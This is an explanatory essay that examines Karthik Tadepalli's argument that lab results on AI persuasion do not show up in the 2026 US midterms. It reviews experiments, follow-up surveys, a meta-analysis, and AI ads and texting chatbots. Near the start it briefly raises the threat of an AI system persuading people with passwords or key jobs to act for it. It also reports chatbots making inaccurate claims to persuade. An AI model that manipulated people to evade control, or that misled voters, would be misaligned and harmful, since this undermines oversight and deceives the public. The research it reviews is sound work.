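# "Where Is All the AI Persuasion?": Karthik Tadepalli's Essay and the Evidence For and Against It

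## What the essay claims and what would count as evidence

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well AI chatbots do this, mostly by having them discuss political questions with paid participants. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems changed people's views more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did.

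Five months later, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) asked why so little of this power shows up in elections and on social media. He argues that success in a study does not carry over to the real world. The essay appeared in his Substack newsletter, Beyond Imitation, on 17 November 2026, two weeks after the US midterm elections. He posted it again the next day on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of the risks of advanced AI.

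Tadepalli is an economist and a research scholar at GovAI, an organisation that studies the governance of AI. According to GovAI's *Karthik Tadepalli* page, he studies the economic effects of transformative AI, including how to design economic evaluations of AI models. Earlier, while finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, he wrote in a self-description on the Roots of Progress Institute's *Karthik Tadepalli* page that he planned to blog about technology policy in developing countries.

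Tadepalli is not a sceptic about AI in general. In an online comment, he recalled that he once thought AI "a nothingburger" and found a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 far too optimistic, and said he had been wrong. Eleven days after the persuasion essay, he published *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), in which he again accepts that something impressive has happened but disputes what people infer from it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the recent speed-up in research at the AI company Anthropic. Tadepalli put the share below half, because a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments.

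Others had noticed the mismatch before Tadepalli. On 1 September the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) suggested in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than showing it in a study. On 5 October Linch (2026) stated the gap, qualified by a bracketed "probably", in the headline of *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Both wrote before the midterms, so neither could use the results.

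### The expectation he starts from

Tadepalli opens with two fears. One is that AI systems could talk voters into things they would not otherwise believe, and so threaten elections and democratic institutions. The other is that an AI system that cannot yet act in the world on its own might undermine human control by convincing people to act for it.

Tadepalli reproduces two social media posts to show that worry about AI persuasion reaches the top of the industry. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it had superhuman general intelligence, and added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". In October 2026 Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including himself, using gaming slang for killing an opponent with a single hit.

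Altman firmly expected AI to gain the ability but said only that consequences "may" follow, and he gave no date and mentioned no election. Experiments with expert persuaders are evidence about the ability, while an election with little sign of AI persuasion is evidence only about the consequences. If Tadepalli is right about the midterms, Altman's forecast could still be correct, but there would be less reason to assume, as people who repeat the forecast commonly do, that the ability would bring the consequences with it.

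The fear about losing human control of AI is even harder to test with votes. An AI system might need to convince only a few people with the right passwords or jobs to help it, and this would not show up in polls or vote counts.

### The argument, step by step

Tadepalli's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. In experiments, the best AI systems change people's views more than the best available human persuaders do.
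2. Every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world can get hold of this technology.
3. If it worked outside experiments as it does inside them, its effects should therefore be visible in elections and on social media.
4. They are not visible.
5. So the experiments are a poor guide to real-world impact.
6. Persuasion is a rare case of a "fuzzy" task, one with no quick and reliable way to grade the result, where people can compare test scores with what happens in the world. The gap is therefore a clue to whether AI progress on easily checked tasks, such as programs that must pass tests, will extend to other fuzzy ones, AI research among them.

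The argument from the visible-effects premise to the conclusion has a standard form: if A then B, not B, so not A. The most doubtful part is "if A then B", because wide availability alone does not make effects visible. Campaigns must also have used the technology, in something like the form that worked in experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues posted their results on 15 June 2026, so a campaign that waited for this evidence had less than five months to build something based on it before election day.

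The messages must also have reached enough people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign's chatbot talks to 2% of voters and raises support for the candidate among them by 5 percentage points, as much as in a good experiment. Support across the whole electorate would then rise by 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 points. A normal poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so it would not reveal the change, even though the chatbot had worked. Had the chatbot reached every voter, support would have risen by 5 points, enough to turn many close races.

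Vote totals could also stay the same if two parties with equally persuasive AI each won over many voters. Tadepalli replies that most of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms came from one side, but this reply would fail for an election in which both sides spent similar amounts.

The claim that experiments are a poor guide is also ambiguous. It could mean that a conversation with an AI system changes fewer minds in ordinary life than in a study. Or it could mean that the conversation changes just as many minds but seldom takes place, because people ignore the message, delete it or never receive it. Tadepalli's subtitle, "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen", suggests the second reading. His explanation of the gap uses both. Participants in a study have agreed to pay attention, but he also suspects that they hold their opinions loosely and trust the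 AI by default, which would make each conversation more persuasive than it would be elsewhere. The distinction matters little to a campaign manager, who cares about votes, but it matters a lot for the inference about fuzzy tasks, because an AI system doing research does not first have to get a stranger's attention.

### What he counts as persuasion

Tadepalli limits the essay to political persuasion and social media, and within those to direct communication of information and opinions. He explicitly excludes manipulated recommendations, so the essay covers a chatbot that tells a voter a new tax will raise rents, but not an AI system that runs a social media platform and quietly shows that voter more posts about rents.

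His reason is that the studies measure direct communication. This seems right for his purpose. To find out whether a driving test predicts safe driving, one would check the accident records of drivers, not cyclists. But his conclusion then applies only to direct communication. If he is right, people have reason to doubt that chatbots arguing about policy will swing elections, but they have no new information about AI systems that choose what people see.

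The experiments also match the real-world evidence less closely than the principle suggests. The strongest experiments involve live conversation, whereas much of Tadepalli's election evidence concerns advertisements, which viewers can't reply to. One of the laboratory successes he cites, in which AI systems raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, tested real behaviour outside politics.

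Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, as "directed social influence and manipulation", which means shifting people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what the persuader wants. This includes building relationships, deceiving people, capturing their attention and even inventing new ideologies or religions. Under this definition, an unremarkable midterm election provides little evidence about AI persuasion, since most of these activities would not show up in a vote count.

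Simon draws the line differently, between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Tadepalli sorts by channel instead. He includes covert foreign campaigns and fake social media accounts because they consist of messages sent to people, although the speaker's identity is a lie even if the arguments are not. A reader who accepts Simon's distinction could believe everything Tadepalli reports about fake accounts but take it as evidence that deception failed, and still think that honest argument by AI is largely untried.

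### How researchers isolate an effect

The essay's claims are easier to judge if you know how a researcher can tell that a message changed someone's mind. Suppose a town is arguing about a new tram line, and a researcher wants to know whether a leaflet makes people favour it.

To test whether a leaflet about trams persuades people, a researcher can take a list of 1,000 residents and toss a coin for each to decide who gets one. This random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, income, how much they already liked trams and everything else, including things the researcher never thought to ask about. Leaving leaflets in the library and later comparing the people who took one with the people who did not would fail, because people who pick up a leaflet about trams probably liked trams already.

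The residents without a leaflet are the control group, and they show what would have happened anyway. Suppose support in the leaflet group rises from 40% to 48% over a month. Petrol prices also rise that month, and support in the control group goes from 40% to 45%. The leaflet's effect is then 3 points (48 minus 45), rather than the 8 points the researcher would have estimated without a control group.

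In a survey experiment, the researcher pays volunteers, randomly assigns some of them to read the leaflet on a screen, and asks for their opinions straight afterwards. A field experiment also assigns people at random, but the leaflet comes through the letterbox as it would in ordinary life, and some residents throw it away unread. If one resident in five reads it, and reading it raises support by 10 points, the survey experiment will find an effect of 10 points and the field experiment an average effect of 2, because the other four-fifths are unaffected. Both results are correct, since the first measures the effect of reading the leaflet and the second measures the effect of sending it to the town.

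Most of the research behind the claim of superhuman persuasion gives the first kind of number, but an election depends on the second. Tadepalli's evidence from the midterms comes from neither design. Nobody randomly assigned states or voters to an election without AI, so he has no control group and has to use opinion polls as a rough estimate of what would have happened without AI. Polls can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to AI.

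### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of no effect

Whether having "found nothing" is evidence of absence depends on how hard someone looked. Catching nothing after leaving baited traps in a dark cellar for a month is evidence that there is no mouse, while glancing in and seeing no mouse is only a lack of evidence that there is one.

For experiments, the difference depends largely on sample size. In the tram study, with 500 people in each group and opinion divided about evenly, chance alone can push the two groups 6 points apart in either direction. (The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is the square root of 0.25/500 + 0.25/500, or about 3.2 points, and the usual 95% range extends about twice that far each way.) If the researcher finds no difference, the leaflet might still have helped or hurt by 3 points. Even if the study found the 3-point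 effect from the earlier example, that result could not be distinguished from chance. With 50,000 people in each group, the range shrinks to about 0.6 points each way, and a finding of no difference would rule out a 3-point effect fairly firmly.

The same idea applies outside experiments. How much an observer should learn from seeing no effect depends on how likely they would have been to see one if it were real. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI messages moved a large number of votes. If an effect that large would have shown up nine times out of ten, seeing nothing should lower that probability to about 9%. If it would have shown up only one time in ten, the probability should fall only to about 47%.

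Tadepalli moves between the two kinds of claim. The heading over his real-world evidence, "But there's no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild", is a claim about what his search found. In his opening he makes a claim about the world, answering a flat "no" to the question of whether persuasion in a study translates into persuasion in the world. Inferring the second claim from the first is sound for very large effects, because somebody would have noticed if AI systems used by only one party had persuaded a tenth of the electorate to change sides. The inference is not sound for small effects, because an effect of half a point could decide a close race and still be indistinguishable from ordinary polling error, so a search like his had little chance of finding it.

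*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) appeared nine days after the essay and was better equipped to detect persuasion. It randomly assigned people to chatbots for two months, with an unmodified chatbot for comparison, and measured a shift of about one point from covert persuasion. This is evidence that the effect is small, which is stronger than a lack of evidence that it is large.

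## Reading the laboratory results

The first step of Tadepalli's argument, that AI systems out-persuade the best available humans in experiments, depends mostly on one paper. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans for data collection and analysis before they had any data. On 9 November 2026, eight days before the essay came out, they posted a revised version with a follow-up survey. Tadepalli does not mention the survey, which makes the effects look considerably less alarming.

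### What happens in one conversation

A typical participant signs up through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research, and earns about £12 an hour. She first says how far she agrees with a policy by answering three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. The average is her starting attitude. The experiments used ten British policies, each stated with its main drawback. One was raising the state pension age, even though people in hard jobs would have to work longer. Others included keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide and backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory.

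Software then pairs her at random with an AI system that argues for the policy, a human who argues for it, or an AI system that chats about a neutral topic. People who get the neutral chat are the control group. Nobody tells her whether her partner is a human or a machine.

She and her partner take turns typing. She can leave after the second turn, and the conversation ends after ten turns, or sooner if either of them is silent for four minutes. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards she answers the same three questions again.

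Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by comparing each group's final attitudes with the control group's, adjusting for people's starting attitudes, the policy, and how many conversations they had already held. Their statistical model also allowed for some persuaders being better than others. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders, but only 19 professional canvassers held all the conversations in their group. One gifted canvasser could therefore raise the group's average, and treating every conversation as independent evidence would make the results look more precise than they were.

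Dropouts could also have biased the results. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants who had a partner never gave a final answer, and in the first two experiments people talking to humans dropped out more often. If those who left were the people humans had persuaded most, the results would overstate the AI systems' advantage. The researchers recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about the missing people, and the AI systems were still more persuasive.

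### How far ahead the AI systems were

The experiments used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. In the policy conversations, the researchers told every model to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in their earlier research. The human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, and competed for £1,000 cash bonuses.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead, in points |
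|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary Prolific participants | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Laypeople who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The AI systems raised agreement by 12.9 points compared with the control group. Subtracting their leads in the table from that figure gives roughly 5 points for random laypeople, 7 for tournament winners and canvassers, and 8 for elite debaters. Elite debaters were therefore less than 4 points ahead of laypeople picked at random from a website, and 4.6 points behind the AI systems.

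Tadepalli writes that AI systems moved views "about 5 points more" than the debaters and canvassers did, which is a fair summary of the measured differences of 4.6 and 5.9 points. This number is a lead over human experts on a 0–100 scale of agreement, and doesn't directly measure how many people changed sides. An average gain of 5 points could mean that every participant went from 30 to 35 and still opposes the policy, or that one in ten went from 20 to 70 while the rest didn't change.

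The best laboratory figure to start from when looking for effects in an election is 12.9 points, which compares a chatbot conversation with no conversation. A voter who never hears from a campaign's chatbot will not usually get 14 minutes with a champion debater instead. The chatbot's 5-point lead over debaters matters to a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a team of trained volunteers. Starting from 12.9 points makes the essay's puzzle bigger, at least before accounting for how long the effect lasts.

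Tadepalli also describes the experiments as "nearly 20,000 conversations on policy issues". That total includes the control group's neutral conversations and an experiment on charitable giving, so the number about policy is lower, but this small error doesn't affect his argument.

His description of the canvassers as "expert political canvassers" matters more. They came from a firm that raises money for charities. Hackenburg and colleagues chose canvassers partly because earlier field experiments had shown that long personal conversations with canvassers can change political attitudes for months. But the people they hired were practised in fundraising, and had seven days to prepare for arguments about topics such as the two-child benefit cap. They also had to type those arguments.

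The task was also unfamiliar to the debaters. Competitive debaters learn to persuade judges with speeches, and before the first experiment each had only about five practice conversations, or an hour and a half in total, with no feedback on how persuasive they had been. One could object that the AI systems beat talented people at a task they had barely practiced.

The second experiment partly answers this. The researchers gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The AI systems kept their lead. Months of practice might still have closed more of the gap, and the rules may have held the humans back. They could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, whereas a campaign volunteer could keep a file of ready-made paragraphs. Hackenburg and colleagues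 acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed the humans down, and warn that the AI systems' advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

The evidence supports Tadepalli's conclusion that the best AI systems out-persuade "the best humans we can find", but only for typed conversations between strangers. It doesn't show that they would out-persuade a friend talking in person or a canvasser on the doorstep.

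### Why more words won

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the humans' replies. Over six replies, that comes to about 1,750 words compared with about 320.

To find out whether this explained the lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI systems down in the second experiment. These had to match the debaters' habits, with an average reply of 51 words and an average wait of 92 seconds before it. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so each day the researchers set a new target with this formula:

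ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of planned conversations already finished, and ℓ is the length to ask for next. If a model has averaged 61 words by the halfway point, compared with the debaters' 51, the formula gives (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words. Averaging 41 words in the second half would bring the model's overall average down to 51.

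When the AI systems were limited to human speed and length, they lost their lead, and coached debaters did as well as they did. The slowed-down systems made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Participants rated them about 12 points lower both for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants felt they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much. However, participants found the slowed-down systems more human.

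This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because slowing the AI down changed its speed, its length and its number of claims all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the average number of claims in each group of persuaders with the group's average effect. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between groups. After they adjusted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. But group averages hide most of the differences between individual conversations. The number of claims also wasn't randomly assigned, so persuaders who made more claims might also have been better informed or more confident.

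An earlier experiment in *Science* provides firmer evidence. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe how Hackenburg and a different group of colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The researchers varied both the models and their instructions. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, models moved opinions by about 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by almost 11 when told to present plenty of facts and evidence. This difference is harder to attribute to the persuader's talent because the researchers chose the instruction.

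The facts did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This could be because someone who reads 37 claims in 14 minutes has less than 25 seconds for each, even if she spends no time typing, and can't look many of them up. Accuracy varied widely between models. An automated system that picked out claims and checked them on the web rated some models more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate.

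In the *Science* experiment, the accuracy of one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, fell from roughly 80% to 60% when its instructions favoured facts over tactics such as storytelling. David Rand, who co-wrote the paper, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A model told to give a great many facts runs out of good ones and adds worse ones.

This explanation of the lead matters for the essay because an advantage that comes from volume depends on people reading several replies of nearly 300 words, and the campaigns that tried AI texting in 2026 could not count on that. If the AI systems had won through charm or psychological insight, one might expect the same advantage in a two-line message.

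### Persuading people to part with money

Changing what people say in a survey is easier than changing what they do. Earlier work had also found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. Conversations packed with information did best at changing attitudes but were less effective at getting people to take political action. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured donations in their fourth experiment.

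The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. Its canvassing team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, so the task was familiar to the canvassers, except that they had to type. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to share concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

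The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence. The difference was 10.8 pence (95% range 6.4 to 15.1). More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, including those about tactics the AI had no instructions to use.

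The researchers call the AI more than three times as effective as the canvassers in the paper's abstract, but dividing the AI's effect of 17.2 pence by the canvassers' 6.4 pence gives about 2.7. Neither ratio is very reliable, because the 95% range for the canvassers' effect runs from zero to 12.8 pence, and a small change in the denominator can change the ratio a lot. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence is much more certain.

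The experiment makes it harder to dismiss the other three as people ticking a different box out of politeness. Still, participants had only just received the money as a bonus, and few people strongly object to Save the Children. Giving up 17 pence of that bonus is very different from voting for a party one has opposed for years. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about higher stakes, and give vote choice as an example.

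### What was left after several months

In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back. A median of 10 months had passed since the conversations in the first two experiments, 5 months since those with the canvassers, and 4.5 months since the donation experiment. People who had discussed policies answered the same questions again.

AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The humans' effects had also shrunk substantially. The researchers had not preregistered this survey, and people who answer an invitation most of a year later may differ from those who ignore it. But a few missing answers would be unlikely to explain such a large fall.

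Other experiments with shorter follow-ups suggest that much of the effect is lost early. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month. In Britain, about half remained, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. These numbers come from different topics and models, so they don't form a single curve, though they are compatible with one.

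In a follow-up survey, people from the donation experiment received a new £1 and could again give some of it away. Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect an effect this time, but the survey could easily have missed a small one. If the effect on donations had faded as fast as the effect on attitudes, about 2.5 pence of the original 17.2 would have remained. Even straight after the conversations, the estimate of AI's effect had a margin of error of about 6 pence either way, and a follow-up with fewer people would have a wider one.

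Tadepalli does not mention this fading when he summarises the studies, although it would have helped his case. If a chatbot persuades a voter in the spring and a pollster calls in the autumn, then on these figures the pollster should find about 2 points of movement on an agreement scale, rather than 13, even if the laboratory result carried over perfectly into ordinary life. Timing would then explain part of the gap between studies and elections, and that part would not be evidence of how hard people are to persuade outside a study.

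A campaign could avoid this fading by talking to voters in the final week before the vote, so fading cannot explain why late AI campaigning would fail, if it did. The effects of human and AI persuasion faded alike, so fading is no reason to prefer one over the other. A campaign, or a chatbot that somebody uses every day, can also repeat its message. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect, and Kalla's eight-week field experiment is one such test.

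### Voters in three countries

Tadepalli next cites a study that Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. It is closer to an election than the study with the ten British policies, because its participants talked about candidates who were running for office at the time.

In late summer 2024, the researchers recruited 2,306 American citizens, who rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. A chatbot then argued for one of the two, chosen at random, over three rounds of messages that took about six minutes. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), but in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, nobody told participants what they were talking to.

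Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that when the chatbots concentrated on policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), where the chatbots moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points. Rand, also a senior author of this study, called that "a shockingly large effect to me". In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

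A person's support for a candidate can rise without changing their vote. Somebody who goes from 10 to 14 out of 100 on Harris will still vote for Trump. Rand said that about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland reported a change in how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV. Lisa Argyle, a social scientist at Purdue University who wrote a commentary on the research, told Science News that a chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

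One plausible reason Canadians and Poles moved so much further is that by September 2024 most Americans had known for years what they thought of Trump. The results from Massachusetts fit this explanation. The same researchers tested a ballot measure there on legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few people can have had lifelong loyalties, and Vargiu and Nai report effects in double figures. The 12.9-point effect on British policies looks similar. None of these comparisons is a controlled test, since the countries and questions differed in many ways. But the effect of AI persuasion in an American election is probably closer to 2 or 4 points per conversation than to 10 or 13.

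Tadepalli says the effects were several times larger than those of typical political ads. This is right for the chatbot that argued for Harris, whose effect Waldron puts at roughly four times that of ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. That implies a typical ad moved people by about 1 point. By that measure, the chatbot that argued for Trump was only about one and a half times as effective as an ad. The 10-point effect in Poland would be about ten times that of an American ad, but perhaps ads also have larger effects in Poland.

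The comparison also counts one conversation against one ad. A conversation took about six minutes and a willing participant, while a television ad usually lasts about half a minute and requires no reply. If a campaign can show an ad to fifty people for every one who agrees to chat, the ad has a much larger total effect, even at a quarter of the effect per person. Political scientists were already used to small effects. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand describes a sense among them that opinions are really hard to change. A shift of 3.9 points is impressive by that standard but still small in absolute terms.

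### The studies before 2025

Tadepalli cites a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, to show that AI systems have been improving. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) looked for experiments that directly compared AI with human persuaders. They kept seven of 112 papers, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The results are better evidence about earlier AI systems than about current ones, because the oldest model included was GPT-3 and the search ended in May 2025, five months before the first of the experiments with debaters began.

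The seven studies measured persuasion in different ways, from five-step agreement scales to the share of people who followed a piece of advice. Hölbling and colleagues combined the results using Hedges' g. This is the difference between the average results for AI and for humans, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), with a small correction for small samples.

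The combined g was 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible, AI was ahead by half a point, and an average lead of more than about 2.3 points was unlikely. A lead of 5 points would be a g of 0.2, so the experiments of 2025 and 2026 produced a result well outside the range for the older studies' average.

Tadepalli explains the change by noting that results varied a lot between the older studies, mostly depending on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. He writes that this "is why" the newest studies, which use the best models in live conversation, find AI pulling ahead.

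The meta-analysis can't support that much. The results did vary a lot, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. But when Hölbling and colleagues tested the language model, the topic and the format one at a time, none of them made a statistically significant difference. The three factors seemed to explain 82% of the differences between studies only when they were combined in one statistical model. That model estimated five effects and a baseline from only 12 data points. With so few, a good fit may be luck, a problem known as overfitting, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have happened here.

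The combined model's results for particular AI systems are odder still. With topic and format held constant, the GPT-3 generation was more persuasive than the GPT-4 generation, which was more persuasive than Claude 3.5 and 3.7, the newest models in the collection. Twelve data points are too few to conclude that AI systems were getting worse at persuasion, as this ranking would suggest. But anyone using the same model to explain why frontier AI systems have pulled ahead would need the opposite result. The model's result on format does match Tadepalli's view, since conversations did much better than single messages.

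The *Science* experiment is a better guide to how much newer models matter, because it tested 19 models in the same kind of conversation. Vargiu and Nai report that every tenfold increase in a model's computing power went with about 1.6 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, adding 5 points would take roughly a thousandfold increase. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 50% more effective. So the "clear trajectory" that Tadepalli sees in these studies is probably due partly to better models and partly to researchers choosing live conversation over single messages and learning which instructions work.

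## Looking for an effect in the 2026 midterm elections

Tadepalli draws three arguments from the midterms of 3 November 2026. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated ads and, in his words, "got crushed". A few campaigns had chatbots text voters, and hardly anyone wrote back. The polls also underestimated Democrats, but if Republican AI messages had caused a late swing, they should have underestimated Republicans. Of these uses of AI, only the chatbots did anything like what the AI systems did in the experiments.

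### What $187 million of AI ads paid for

The spending figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks American political advertising. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that the group had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026 and 164 by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports 220 by mid-October, in 34 states. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the total after the election. The October figure for the Republican share of spending comes from EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026).

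| When | AI ads found | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | – | – |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% (Deck) | about 90% (Tadepalli) |

In the whole 2024 cycle, the group had identified less than $50,000 of such spending.

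In the last row, Deck gives 90% as the Republican share of the ads, while Tadepalli gives it as the share of the money. Tadepalli's version is more likely to be right. For the share of ads to rise from 81% to 90% in under a month, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more AI ads while everyone else released none. The share of spending only had to rise from 88% to 90%. The imbalance Tadepalli relies on is real, at least among the ads the researchers found.

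They found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. A fabricated video of a senator is much easier to find this way than a script that a consultant drafted with a chatbot. Greenwood cites a survey in which 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools at work at least weekly, and lists writing ad scripts and fundraising emails among the common uses. More Republicans than Democrats reported daily use, so the search method probably doesn't fully explain the imbalance. But if AI had improved the wording of thousands of ordinary ads for both parties, the $187 million figure wouldn't include them.

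The dollar amounts are estimates of what sponsors spent on each ad, not on AI itself, and an ad counts in full even if AI made only part of it. A few days before the election, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put ad spending for the cycle at over $7 billion. Advertisers therefore spent about 36 dollars on other ads for every dollar they spent on identified AI ads.

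These ads used AI mostly for their visuals. In one of the best known, Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, attacked Senator John Cornyn, his rival in the Republican primary, with a fabricated 40-second video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic Senate candidate (Deseret News, 2026). The New York Times reported that AI had let Republicans show their opponents alongside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton (quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms*, 2026).

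Linking an opponent to someone voters dislike is an old tactic, and a studio could have made the same video with actors or animators for more money. It would presumably have been just as convincing. In the experiments, the AI chose the arguments, supplied dozens of facts and answered objections. An ad with AI-generated pictures does none of these things. If all these ads had failed, we would have learned something about fabricated video but very little about the ability to persuade in conversation that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

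### Why the Republican defeat proves little about the ads

Tadepalli, citing the journalism institute Poynter, says the campaigns acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective. This is some evidence, since people don't usually volunteer that they've just wasted a lot of money. But unless a campaign ran an experiment, it doesn't know how many votes it would have got with different ads.

He adds that the defeat of the party behind most of the spending underscores the point. But a party can advertise effectively and still lose because the economy is bad or its president is unpopular. Republicans also did most of the recent spending on Senate ads in general. In the two weeks to 11 October, ad spending on behalf of Republican Senate candidates was $267 million, compared with $196 million for Democrats, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The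 Republican lead had been even larger in the previous two weeks. If losing after outspending the other side shows that AI ads don't persuade, it equally shows that ads in general don't persuade, which few campaign managers would accept.

Comparing races with many AI ads to races with few would be a better test, but still a poor one, because the two groups would differ even before the ads ran. Campaigns spend more where they expect a close result, and a candidate who is slipping may be more willing to try a deepfake.

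The AI ads may even have hurt the candidates they were meant to help. Researchers for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos, and voters trusted a video significantly less when it carried one, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. In another survey for the same foundation, which Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they had never said. Only 27% of the AI ads found by October had a disclaimer, so the label can't have put off most viewers, but voters who recognised a fake without being told might have reacted similarly. If so, campaigns would have a reason to avoid obvious fakes, but this wouldn't be evidence that a well-informed chatbot can't change anyone's mind.

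### How the campaign chatbots worked

Chatbots that text voters are a much closer match to the experiments, and Tadepalli rightly calls this the medium where one might expect AI to shine. In a typical system, the campaign supplies the candidate's biography, positions and events, and the company uses them to prepare an AI agent (Campaigns & Elections, *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, on the company Convos). The campaign then sends a "starter text" to a list of voters, and the AI takes over if someone replies. Convos co-founder Tom Carroll says in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* that voters who get a text can write back at any time during the rest of the campaign and ask whatever they like.

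The Republican strategist Eric Wilson said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a human writes and sends the first message in almost all cases. So the AI usually has no part in the hardest step, getting a stranger to answer, and can influence only the people who reply.

It is hard to say how many campaigns used these systems. Convos told NPR in July that it had worked with 10 campaigns the year before, was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that target. The companies said their clients prefer not to go public. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, said candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and aren't sure how the public will react. Tadepalli's "a few campaigns" is therefore probably too low, although he could have read about only a small number.

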